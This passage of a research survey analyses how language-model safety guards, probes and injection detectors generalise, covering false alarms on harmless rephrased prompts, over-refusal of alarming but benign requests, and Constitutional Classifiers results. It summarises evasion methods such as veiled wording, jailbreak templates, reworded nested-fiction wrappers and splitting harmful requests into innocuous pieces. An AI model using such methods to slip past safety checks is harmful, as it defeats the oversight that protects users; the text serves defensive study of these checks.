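In their main experiment, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in harmful prompts with harmless ones, keeping the grammar and length the same, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They trained probes on the original harmful prompts and on either Alpaca or Dolly, then tested them on the edited prompts. Accuracy fell from at least 98.6% to between 8% and 37%.

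The edited prompts are harmless, but the probes flagged 63% to 92% of them. Each flag is a false alarm and lowers accuracy. This result is easy to misread because Wang and colleagues write at one point that a classifier that understood harm should do worse on the edited prompts, and one of their table captions describes accuracy on these prompts as high.

GPT-4o then rephrased the edited prompts while keeping their harmless meaning. The researchers report that accuracy in identifying these prompts as benign recovered to between 82.7% and 100%. The table gives the equivalent false-positive rates for probes trained with Alpaca as the safe data.

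| Main model | Source of the prompts | Flagged after the edit | Flagged after the edit and paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | AdvBench | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | HarmBench | 75.5% | 9.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AdvBench | 79.4% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench | 79.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AdvBench | 73.6% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | HarmBench | 63.5% | 0% |

The prompts were as harmless before the paraphrase as after it, so their phrasing must have caused most of the false alarms. The difference between questions and commands probably doesn't explain the false alarms, since AdvBench, HarmBench and Alpaca all consist mostly of commands.

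This is good evidence that these probes don't rely mainly on a feature that tracks harm. But we can't tell from it whether they add up surface features or match stored examples, because either would cause false alarms on harmless near-copies of attacks. Either would also produce the recovery, because the paraphrase removes the phrasing and moves the prompt away from the harmful original.

The training data also did little to separate harm from phrasing. Every prompt phrased like those in AdvBench was harmful, so the probes could have used either cue to tell the classes apart. As in Dasgupta and colleagues' cue-conflict condition, the test shows only which cue the probes learned more readily, in this case phrasing.

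To help separate the two accounts, researchers could compare edited prompts whose originals were in the training data with those whose originals weren't. If the classifier matches stored examples, it should raise more false alarms in the first group, whereas a surface feature common to the whole dataset should affect both groups about equally. Wang and colleagues seem to have tested the two groups together. One of their sources, MaliciousInstruct, has 100 prompts, and its results include figures such as 11% and 37%. Those figures would be impossible if they had tested only the 20 prompts held out by a 20% test split.

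The researchers also didn't paraphrase the harmful originals. If the probes had still flagged the paraphrases, we would know they used some information about harm as well as phrasing.

The language models may represent harm better than these probes suggest. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether a prompt was harmful, they answered with at least 96.5% accuracy on Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models understand harm but the probes fail to use that understanding. However, they tested only the original prompts, which a classifier can largely separate by vocabulary, so the edited prompts would have been a harder test.

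David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, tried to make this information easier for a probe to read. After the user's message, they added an instruction to classify the input, and they took the activations at the end of that instruction. In LODO tests, this raised average AUC by 3.8 points on Llama, 3.2 on Gemma and 0.6 on Qwen. On Llama and Gemma, the labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as "malicious" and "benign", so the improvement didn't depend on attack vocabulary in the instruction. But they don't claim that their probes detect harm itself.

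### Harmless prompts with alarming words

XSTest checks whether a system overreacts to alarming words. It has 250 harmless prompts, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, and 200 harmful ones that use the same words. Wang and colleagues' probes flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless prompts.

Those probes had no prompts of this kind in their safe training data. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on XSTest itself. He divided it into eight groups, each containing harmless prompts and their harmful counterparts, and tested the probes on each group after training on the other seven. A probe tested on harmless and harmful uses of "kill" had therefore not been trained on either. The probes' average AUCs on four models ranged from 0.88 to 0.93, compared with an AUC of 0.73 for the best classifier that used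 only the text.

Matching on wording can't easily explain these results. Two prompts that differ by a word or two have nearly the same closest training examples, so a classifier that matched wording would give them similar scores. A probe could instead match examples by their activations, but this would work only if the activations already grouped prompts by something close to harm.

The probes did less well on OR-Bench, a separate benchmark of harmless prompts that sound harmful and prompts that its moderation process judged toxic. Their AUCs were 0.67 to 0.84, compared with 0.64 for the text classifier. Tsatsos also gives the share of prompts they flagged at their default threshold:

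| Type of prompt | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Toxic | 59% to 81% |
| Harmless but alarming | 29% to 42% |
| Everyday instructions | 0% to 3% |

The probes flagged alarming but harmless prompts far more often than everyday instructions, but less often than toxic ones. They seem to respond both to how harmful a prompt looks and to something closer to actual harm. Training on contrasting pairs improved results on other XSTest pairs, but much of the improvement disappeared on harmless prompts written by other people using a different method.

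### Over-blocking by injection detectors

Fine-tuned text classifiers make similar errors. In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) looked for words that rank much higher by frequency in prompt injections than in ordinary prompts, then kept 113 that human reviewers also associated with attacks. To build a test set called NotInject, they had GPT-4o-mini write 339 harmless sentences containing one, two or three of these trigger words, such as "ignore" in a question about a warning message.

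| Detector | Attacks caught | Other harmless prompts flagged | NotInject prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 97.1% | 73.2% | 99.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 48.6% | 13.8% | 43.4% |
| Lakera Guard | 53.2% | 9.1% | 12.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 28.3% | 4.8% | 0.3% |
| InjecGuard | 77.4% | 14.3% | 12.7% |

ProtectAI's detector is the clearest case of trigger words causing false alarms, because it flagged three times as many NotInject prompts as other harmless prompts. PromptGuard flagged nearly all of NotInject, but it also flagged 73% of the other harmless prompts, so trigger words explain only some of its false alarms. Llama Guard 3 had almost no false alarms on NotInject, but it also caught few injections, which it wasn't designed to detect.

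Li and Liu also gave their own detector every token in its vocabulary, one at a time, and found that some single tokens triggered an "attack" verdict. This fits surface features better than example matching, because a classifier that adds up features could give one token enough weight to decide the verdict, whereas a single token isn't much like any whole stored prompt. But single tokens are very different from the training data, so the detector might treat the same tokens differently in full sentences.

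The researchers then wrote harmless prompts around these tokens and retrained the detector with them, producing the version in the table. *PIGuard* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced this version under the new name PIGuard. This same detector missed nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks in Liu's study, so reducing trigger-word errors didn't make it reliable on unfamiliar attacks.

*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tests newer guards on NotInject and breaks down the results by the number of trigger words. IBM's Granite guard flagged 1.8% of prompts with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three. Qwen3Guard's rate rose from 0% to 3.5% (four of 113 prompts). The rates would rise this way if the guards add up learned features, because each trigger word increases the total. They could also rise if the guards match stored examples and each trigger word brings the prompt closer to known attacks.

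### Keeping the harm and changing the wording

Bassani and Sanchez (2025), in *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, ran the opposite test on 13 guards and on one general-purpose model with two different prompts. They veiled 100 clearly unsafe requests with euphemisms, metaphors or ambiguous language. They also placed the original requests, and 100 safe ones, inside 84 jailbreak templates from online forums. The table gives results for nine of the guards.

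| Guard | Plain requests missed | Veiled requests missed | Unsafe requests in templates flagged | Safe requests in templates flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3, 2B | 1% | 3% | 100% | 22% |
| Granite Guardian 3, 8B | 0% | 7% | 100% | 53% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 1% | 9% | 100% | 85% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 1% | 6% | 100% | 45% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 3% | 34% | 95% | 15% |
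| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 1% | 32% | 90% | 8% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 26% | 51% | 70% | 2% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 28% | 49% | 71% | 7% |
| MD-Judge, 7B | 3% | 39% | 100% | 89% |

The larger Llama Guard 3 missed 1% of the plain requests and 32% of the veiled ones. It therefore depends partly on blunt wording, but it still caught about two-thirds of the veiled requests. Some misses may also have come from real ambiguity, since a veiled request gives even a classifier that tracks harm less evidence of harm.

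The Granite guards caught nearly all the veiled requests. Bassani and Sanchez didn't write veiled versions of the safe requests, so the high catch rate could partly reflect a tendency to flag odd phrasing. The guards clearly tended to flag odd spelling. When the researchers replaced letters with similar-looking characters, the four Granite guards caught at least 99% of the unsafe requests but also flagged 92% to 99% of the safe ones.

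### Harmless requests in attack wrappers

The template results show that guards can refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, as Maple and colleagues suspect some whole AI systems do. The researchers suggest reading safety scores alongside measures of capability, because a system can be safe simply by doing nothing.

MD-Judge flagged every unsafe request in a template, but it also flagged 89% of the safe ones. The gap was only 11 percentage points, so its verdict depended mostly on the template. The larger Llama Guard 3 had a gap of 82 points, the largest of all 15 models. A guard that detects fewer unsafe requests can therefore be better at distinguishing them from safe ones when both are in templates.

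Some of these false alarms may be correct under another policy. A few templates might be harmful in themselves, and a developer might want to block every jailbreak attempt, whatever it contains. Bassani and Sanchez couldn't tell how much of the problem came from harmful templates and how much from overfitting to jailbreaks in the training data.

Bassani and Sanchez also tested DeepInception, an attack that places the request inside nested fictional scenes. The Granite guards missed at most 2% of unsafe requests in this wrapper, but three of the four also flagged at least 92% of the safe ones. Bassani and Sanchez then reworded the wrapper while keeping its logic. The 2B version of Granite Guardian 3 missed 55% to 98% of the unsafe requests in the reworded wrapper, depending on the type of scene, and the 8B version missed 8% to 27%. The 2B version had apparently depended on the wrapper's exact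 wording, either through distinctive phrases or through close matches with training examples.

The researchers suspect that the guards had trained on DeepInception or something similar. Testing safe requests in the reworded wrapper would have shown whether the false alarms also disappeared. If they had, that would have confirmed that the guards responded to the original wording rather than to nested fiction in general.

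A high false-positive rate on wrapped requests doesn't by itself show that the wrapper is responsible. In *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026), one guard flagged 44% of harmless texts in a wrapper and 45% without one, so the wrapper made almost no difference. The guard over-blocked plain text in general, but flagged only 25% of encoded harmful requests.

### Larger and newer guards

Larger guards don't consistently make fewer of these errors. Bassani and Sanchez's data include four pairs of guards that differ mainly in size. The larger guard had fewer false alarms on wrapped safe requests in two pairs and more in the other two. On veiled requests, the guards in each pair differed by at most four percentage points, which is a small difference on only 100 prompts. Larger main models didn't improve Wang and colleagues' probes either. With BeaverTailsEval as the unsafe training data, the probe on Llama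 3.1 8B caught 29% of HarmBench's requests, compared with 13% for the probe on the 70B version.

Newer versions of a guard aren't always better. Llama Guard 3 8B missed 32% of veiled requests, compared with 50% for Llama Guard 2. But between versions 3 and 3.1, the smaller Granite guard's false alarm rate on safe requests in templates rose from 22% to 85%, and the larger one's fell only from 53% to 45%.

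Recent guards seem less sensitive to single alarming words than the early injection detectors. The evidence includes the low false-positive rates on NotInject and a result in *HE-Guardrail* (2026), where Llama Guard rejected only 2.2% of 1,000 OR-Bench prompts. The rate for Tsatsos' probes on harmless but alarming prompts was 29% to 42%, though the two studies may have used different parts of OR-Bench, so the gap could be smaller than it looks. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) still found false alarms when words such as "bomb" appeared in historical or medical discussions.

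Fewer false alarms also don't guarantee that a guard recognises harm in new wording. Qwen3Guard flagged almost none of the harmless trigger-word prompts, but it missed most of the harmful requests that Young had framed in new ways. Robustness can vary between tasks too. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) added retrieved documents to several guards' inputs. On average, this changed 10.9% of their verdicts on user queries, usually from right to wrong. Two guards based on GPT-oss, OpenAI's open-weight models, changed their verdicts on those queries less often than the Llama Guard models did, but the smaller one changed its verdicts most often of all the guards when judging a main model's answers.

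## Adding examples, generated variants or a written policy

When developers find that an attack gets past their guard, they can train the guard on the examples they have found. They can also generate many variants of those examples, or write rules and use them to produce training data. If the guard takes a written policy as input with each prompt, they can edit the policy without changing the guard's weights. How well any of these methods works on the next attack depends on what the guard learns from the new information.

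### One example of each attack

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) measured how well a guard defends against an attack after the guard's developers have seen very few examples of it. They used six attack strategies and made a second version of each to test the updated guard on unfamiliar attacks.

| Attack strategy | Change in the unseen version |
|---|---|
| Repeated rewriting by a language model | Adds translation and misspelling |
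| Request nested in a writing or coding task | Uses a different task |
| Asking the model to change its rules | Adds another instruction |
| Many examples of harmful answers in the prompt | Includes more examples |
| Gradual escalation over several messages | Encodes the messages |
| Encoding | Uses a different code |

The attacks targeted GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, each with Llama Guard 2 screening its inputs. These models are now old, so we can learn little about current guards from the exact figures, but the comparison between ways of updating a guard is still useful.

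In the main experiment, the developers have one successful example of each strategy. Peng and colleagues gave this example to another language model, which summarised the strategy and then wrote a similar attack for a different harmful request. They made 1,000 attempts to generate such variants for each strategy. Five methods then used the examples, the variants and harmless prompts from WildChat, a public collection of queries to ChatGPT.

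| Method | How it uses the attacks |
|---|---|
| Regular expressions | A language model writes text patterns that match the attacks, and the system blocks any prompt that fits one |
| Embedding classifier | Logistic regression learns to separate the embeddings of attacks from those of harmless prompts |
| Guard Fine-tuning | Llama Guard 2 trains further on the attacks and harmless prompts |
| Guard Few-shot | Llama Guard 2 receives the five attacks most similar to the new prompt as examples |
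| Defence prompt | A language model writes a reminder about safety, which the system adds to the user's prompt |

Fine-tuning worked best. Averaged over the three main models, it cut the rate of successful attacks by 99.6% on the familiar versions and 93.6% on the unseen ones. That left 0.4% and 6.4% of the original success rate, a 16-fold difference. Peng and colleagues set the new threshold so that the system refused about as many prompts as before, so the guard didn't improve simply by flagging more prompts. However, Llama Guard 2 had probably not been trained on WildChat before, and the researchers note that some of the benefit may come from learning to recognise WildChat prompts as safe.

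Regular expressions also did well on the familiar versions, reducing successful attacks more than 15-fold, but they and the embedding classifier lost more of their effectiveness on the unseen versions than the other two guard methods did. This is unsurprising for regular expressions, which depend on exact text. The embedding classifier and Guard Few-shot use the same small embedding model, but the classifier adds up features of a prompt, while Guard Few-shot uses the embeddings only to find the nearest attacks. Guard Few-shot, the method built around similar examples, held up better.

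This result doesn't show that example matching works better. After the search, Llama Guard 2 reads the five attacks and the new prompt, and its eight billion parameters and earlier safety training help it interpret them. We therefore can't attribute its verdicts to the examples alone, and the same is true of Class-RAG, Meta's retrieval-based guard. Guard Few-shot was also less effective than fine-tuning on the familiar versions, so its performance had less room to fall.

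The observed examples included every strategy, so the experiment tests guards on new variants of known attacks. A guard could do well on it and still be unable to catch a new attack family.

### Why variants help under both accounts

Peng and colleagues also varied the number of attempts at generating variants, from none to 1,000 per strategy. The fine-tuned guard's average attack success rate, over familiar and unseen versions together, fell from 12% with no variants to about 1.3% with the most. They kept the training set the same size by repeating attacks when they had fewer variants, so the improvement must have come from the variety of the attacks. The success rate roughly halved for regular expressions and the embedding classifier, and hardly improved for the defence prompt.

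Feature combination can explain why variety helps. Suppose a classifier adds the weights of two features, one for an attack's wrapper and one for the topic of its request. If the only attack in the training data has to score 2 and training penalizes large weights, each feature gets a weight of 1. A new attack with the same wrapper but a different topic then scores only 1.

Now suppose the developers put the same wrapper around n topics, each with a feature of its own. Training minimises

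w² + n · t², where w + t = 2

and the solution is

w = 2n / (n + 1)

With nine topics, w is 1.8, so an attack on a tenth topic scores 1.8 instead of 1. The classifier has learned from the variants that the attacks share the wrapper.

Example matching explains the improvement just as easily. Take a similarity of e^(−distance), as before, and suppose the new attack is at a distance of 2 from the one observed attack and 1 from a harmless prompt on the same topic. The probability of "unsafe" is

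e^(−2) / (e^(−2) + e^(−1)) ≈ 0.27

If the developers add a variant on a closely related topic, at a distance of 0.5 from the new attack, the probability rises to about 0.67. The classifier now gives the right answer because the new attack has an unsafe neighbour, but it still hasn't learned which part of the prompt matters.

Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by withholding all variants on a group of related topics, such as financial crime, and testing the guard on attacks about those topics. The remaining variants should help almost as much as the full set if the guard combines features, but much less if it matches examples. Peng and colleagues spread their variants evenly over different harmful requests, so their results fit both explanations.

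In the additive example, the classifier catches the new attack because it puts nearly all the weight on the wrapper, which isn't harmful in itself. The fine-tuned guard may have done the same. Its safe training prompts were ordinary WildChat queries rather than harmless requests in attack wrappers, so it could reduce its training error by treating the wrappers as unsafe.

Some of the generated attacks would have encouraged this. In one case, the language model was supposed to write an attack that asked for a bomb, but wrote a request for a device to warn a community of an emergency. Peng and colleagues report many such failures and don't seem to have filtered them out. Their training sets had about 5,000 attacks for GPT-4o, where five strategies worked, and 6,000 for the other models, which matches 1,000 attempts per strategy with none removed. When a guard trains on a harmless request in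 a wrapper, labelled "unsafe", the example is direct evidence that the wrapper determines the label. The refusal rate on WildChat wouldn't show whether the guard had learned this, because ordinary prompts rarely have such wrappers.

### Training data from written rules

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic started from written rules instead of observed attacks. Their "constitution" lists categories of harmful and harmless content. For a classifier that screens for chemical weapons, the harmful categories include acquiring restricted chemicals, and the harmless ones include high-school chemistry and the chemistry of cooking.

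A language model that has not learned to refuse then writes requests in each category, with harmful and harmless answers, and a second model removes any refusals. The researchers translate and paraphrase these examples and insert them into known types of jailbreak, sometimes combining several changes. They fine-tune language models on the results, one to screen the user's input and one to screen the main model's output. The full list of rules therefore affects the classifiers only through these examples, although the input classifier also receives a short description of its task with each prompt.

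For an early version of the system, Sharma and colleagues applied these changes to both harmful and harmless examples. Peng and colleagues' data lacked this contrast. Sharma and colleagues deliberately made one exception, where the wrapper itself violates the policy. Their input classifier should flag any attempt to teach the main model a code, whatever the coded message contains.

Adding examples generated from the harmless categories improved robustness by more than 40%, even though the classifiers already had a fixed pool of harmless text to learn from. Sharma and colleagues divided these categories into harmless chemistry, harmful requests unrelated to chemistry (such as phishing) and ordinary topics such as gardening. Removing any one of the three made the classifiers worse, especially the output classifier.

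Example matching could explain the effect of the ordinary topics even if an example about gardening has little influence on the score of a chemical-weapons request. The researchers set each classifier's threshold using harmless prompts. Without the gardening examples, the classifier might give higher scores to ordinary prompts. The researchers would then have to raise the threshold, and the classifier would miss more attacks even if their scores stayed the same.

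The starting model also affects what the classifier learns from the examples. Sharma and colleagues got better results from the version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with only general pretraining than from versions trained further as an assistant. They suggest that training to refuse harmful requests had taught the assistant versions a broader definition of harm. Their classifier covers only chemical weapons, so they label a phishing request "harmless".

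They also put labelled examples in the prompt of a larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without fine-tuning it. They chose examples it had previously got wrong. More examples generally helped, but with 32 it still did worse than the fine-tuned Haiku classifiers. Those classifiers had trained on far more examples, so this doesn't show that a model learns more from an example in training than from the same example in its prompt.

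Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked 95% of test attacks with the fine-tuned classifiers and 14% without them. The tests included wrappers that were not in the training data. On 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points.

False alarms were much more common near the boundary between harmless and harmful chemistry. The classifiers flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, and 26% of those in GPQA, which has difficult expert-written questions. Both accounts predict this, because advanced chemistry shares vocabulary with the harmful examples and probably lies close to them. When Sharma and colleagues held robustness constant, larger classifiers generally raised fewer false alarms on these questions. This suggests that the errors depend partly on how well the model represents chemistry, not only on its training examples.

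### Results against human attackers

Sharma and colleagues also paid people to attack an earlier prototype. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all harmful questions in a field. Nobody found one that got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, so this result doesn't show that a usable classifier would have resisted the attacks as well. The team tested the later classifiers, which blocked far less ordinary traffic, on the fixed set of test attacks instead.

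Anthropic's further testing, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that attackers could split a harmful request into pieces that looked harmless, or get the main model to disguise its answer so that nobody could understand it without the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues responded with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. They trained it using the existing method for input classifiers and added nothing for the new task. The improvement therefore probably came from giving the classifier more evidence, rather than from teaching it to recognise these particular attacks.

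Human attackers tested four systems. The table shows the number of "high-risk vulnerabilities", which are attacks that got answers to more than five of eight target questions, with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
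| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The production system has the lowest rate of discovered vulnerabilities, but that rate is based on a single discovery. At the first system's rate, we would expect 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. This calculation treats attempts as independent, but people build on their earlier attempts. The systems also protected different main models, and the researchers changed the questions and payments between some of the tests. The results make an improvement likely but don't measure its size very well.

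The production system screens every exchange with a linear probe on the main model's activations, then sends about 5.5% of traffic to a fine-tuned classifier. In a separate analysis, Cunningham and colleagues found that training the probe on more than about a quarter of their examples didn't improve it. If the probe worked by matching exchanges to similar training examples, more examples should have kept helping by filling gaps. The plateau is more consistent with the probe combining learned features, as we might expect for a linear probe. This is weak evidence, however, because only about 1.4% of the test attacks succeeded against the best probe, which left little room for improvement.

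The probe and a fine-tuned classifier also agreed less in their scores on jailbreak attempts than two fine-tuned classifiers did, even though all three had learned from the same kind of data. So what a classifier learns from an example seems to depend on the representation it works with. Averaging the probe's score with a fine-tuned classifier's caught more attacks than either did alone.

Adaptive attackers have defeated many defences that did well on fixed tests. No participant in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade, but experts outside the programme defeated it with automated tools and a great deal of effort.

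Recent information about deployed classifiers mostly concerns over-blocking. In *Claude Opus 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports Anthropic's claim that the classifiers on that model trigger 85% less often than earlier ones. He also reports that their trigger rate on the FrontierBench benchmark fell from 42% to 5%. These figures don't show whether the classifiers still catch as many attacks. Some of the remaining blocks on harmless requests aren't classification errors. The safety filters deliberately block requests to look for vulnerabilities in compiled software, although some people have legitimate reasons to ask. More training on the same rule wouldn't remove these blocks, because the rule covers those requests.

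### Guards that read a policy

Editing a guard's policy works only if the guard can apply rules it hasn't trained on. ShieldGemma's lower F1 score on the financial policy, mentioned earlier, suggests that some guards don't do this well. To see whether guard training was responsible, Liu and colleagues tested five guards and the general-purpose models they were built from on that policy and on a familiar one. The table gives their F1 scores for detecting unsafe queries.

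| Guard | Guard, familiar policy | Guard, financial policy | General model, familiar policy | General model, financial policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Granite Guardian, 8B | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

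Four of the five general models did better than the corresponding guard on the financial policy. Most of the general models lost little or nothing on the financial queries, so those queries can't simply have been harder. The larger Llama Guard caught 55% of the unsafe financial queries, while the corresponding general model caught 83% with almost the same precision. Guard training had apparently made the model less able to apply a new policy.

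Liu and colleagues trained a small general model, Llama 3.2 1B, as a guard in the usual way, with the same policy in front of every training query. On financial queries, its F1 score was 0.71 for deciding whether a query was unsafe but only 0.02 for naming the rule it broke. The model had probably learned what unsafe queries tend to look like, either as features or as examples, and could ignore the policy because it never changed.

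Their remedy, Augmented Policy Training, changes the policy during training. One method deletes between one and five risk categories at random. The other uses a language model to edit the rules so that a previously safe query breaks one of them, and then relabels the query "unsafe". The training data therefore contain the same query with both labels, under different policies. To get both right, a classifier has to use the policy, because comparing the queries alone can't tell the two cases apart.

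The table gives results for Llama 3.2 1B on the financial policy.

| Training | Precision | Detection rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None as a guard | 38% | 98% | 0.54 |
| Usual guard training | 99% | 55% | 0.71 |
| Usual training with duplicated data | 99% | 51% | 0.67 |
| Category deletion | 98% | 64% | 0.77 |
| Rule editing | 50% | 100% | 0.67 |
| Deletion and editing | 90% | 78% | 0.83 |

Duplicating the data didn't help, so the improvement came from varying the policies rather than training on more examples. Rule editing alone made the guard flag everything, probably because the edits only ever turned safe queries into unsafe ones. The combined method raised the F1 score for naming the broken rule from 0.02 to 0.39, which suggests the guard had begun to use the policy but still often misapplied it.

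The gain was smaller for a second model, Gemma 2 2B. Its F1 score on the financial policy fell from 0.81 to 0.75 after the usual guard training, but only to 0.80 after guard training with the changed policies.

Guards also missed a larger share of violations for some unfamiliar rules than for others. Across seven models, they missed an average of 57% of violations of the rule on impartiality in financial services, but 17% for the rule on personal information, which overlaps with general safety policies. Familiarity doesn't fully explain the difference, since they missed just 20% of violations of the rule on financial misconduct.

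Liu and colleagues didn't study jailbreaks designed to evade the guards, so a developer can't assume that adding a sentence about a new wrapper to a guard's policy will make the guard detect it, particularly if the wrapper hides the harmful request.

### Rules and examples in the prompt

A prompt can contain either a written rule or labelled examples from which the guard has to work out a rule. In the partial-exposure test described earlier, Chan and colleagues' small transformers followed a rule when the examples were in the training data but relied on overall similarity when the examples were in the prompt.

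Training also affected which strategy these transformers used. Chan and colleagues first trained them on tasks that they could solve by either applying a rule or comparing similarity, and they relied on similarity. When the researchers instead trained a transformer on prompts whose correct answers required a rule, it learned to apply rules to new examples in its prompt. Making the small transformers larger did not have this effect. The researchers suggest that large pretrained language models can follow rules in this way because language contains enough rule-like patterns for them to learn how.

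Augmented Policy Training may work for a similar reason. In the usual guard training, a model can succeed without using the policy, while training on edited policies rewards it for using them. But Chan and colleagues' prompts contained examples and no written rules, so this is only an analogy.

Chan and colleagues' results are more directly relevant to Guard Few-shot, which receives examples in its prompt. The five examples it retrieves are all attacks, so if they share a wrapper, none of them shows that the wrapper can also contain a harmless request. A guard that relied on overall similarity would tend to flag such a request, and could miss a harmful one in a reworded wrapper. Chan and colleagues' pretrained model with seven billion parameters was less rule-based than the one with 70 billion, so a guard with eight billion might well make these errors.

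Researchers could test whether a guard uses a written rule differently from examples by giving one copy of it a rule about an attack and another copy five examples of that attack. They would then compare the two copies on harmless requests in the attack's original wrapper and harmful requests in a reworded wrapper. If the guard applies the rule but only matches the examples, the copy with the rule should make fewer errors on both kinds of request.
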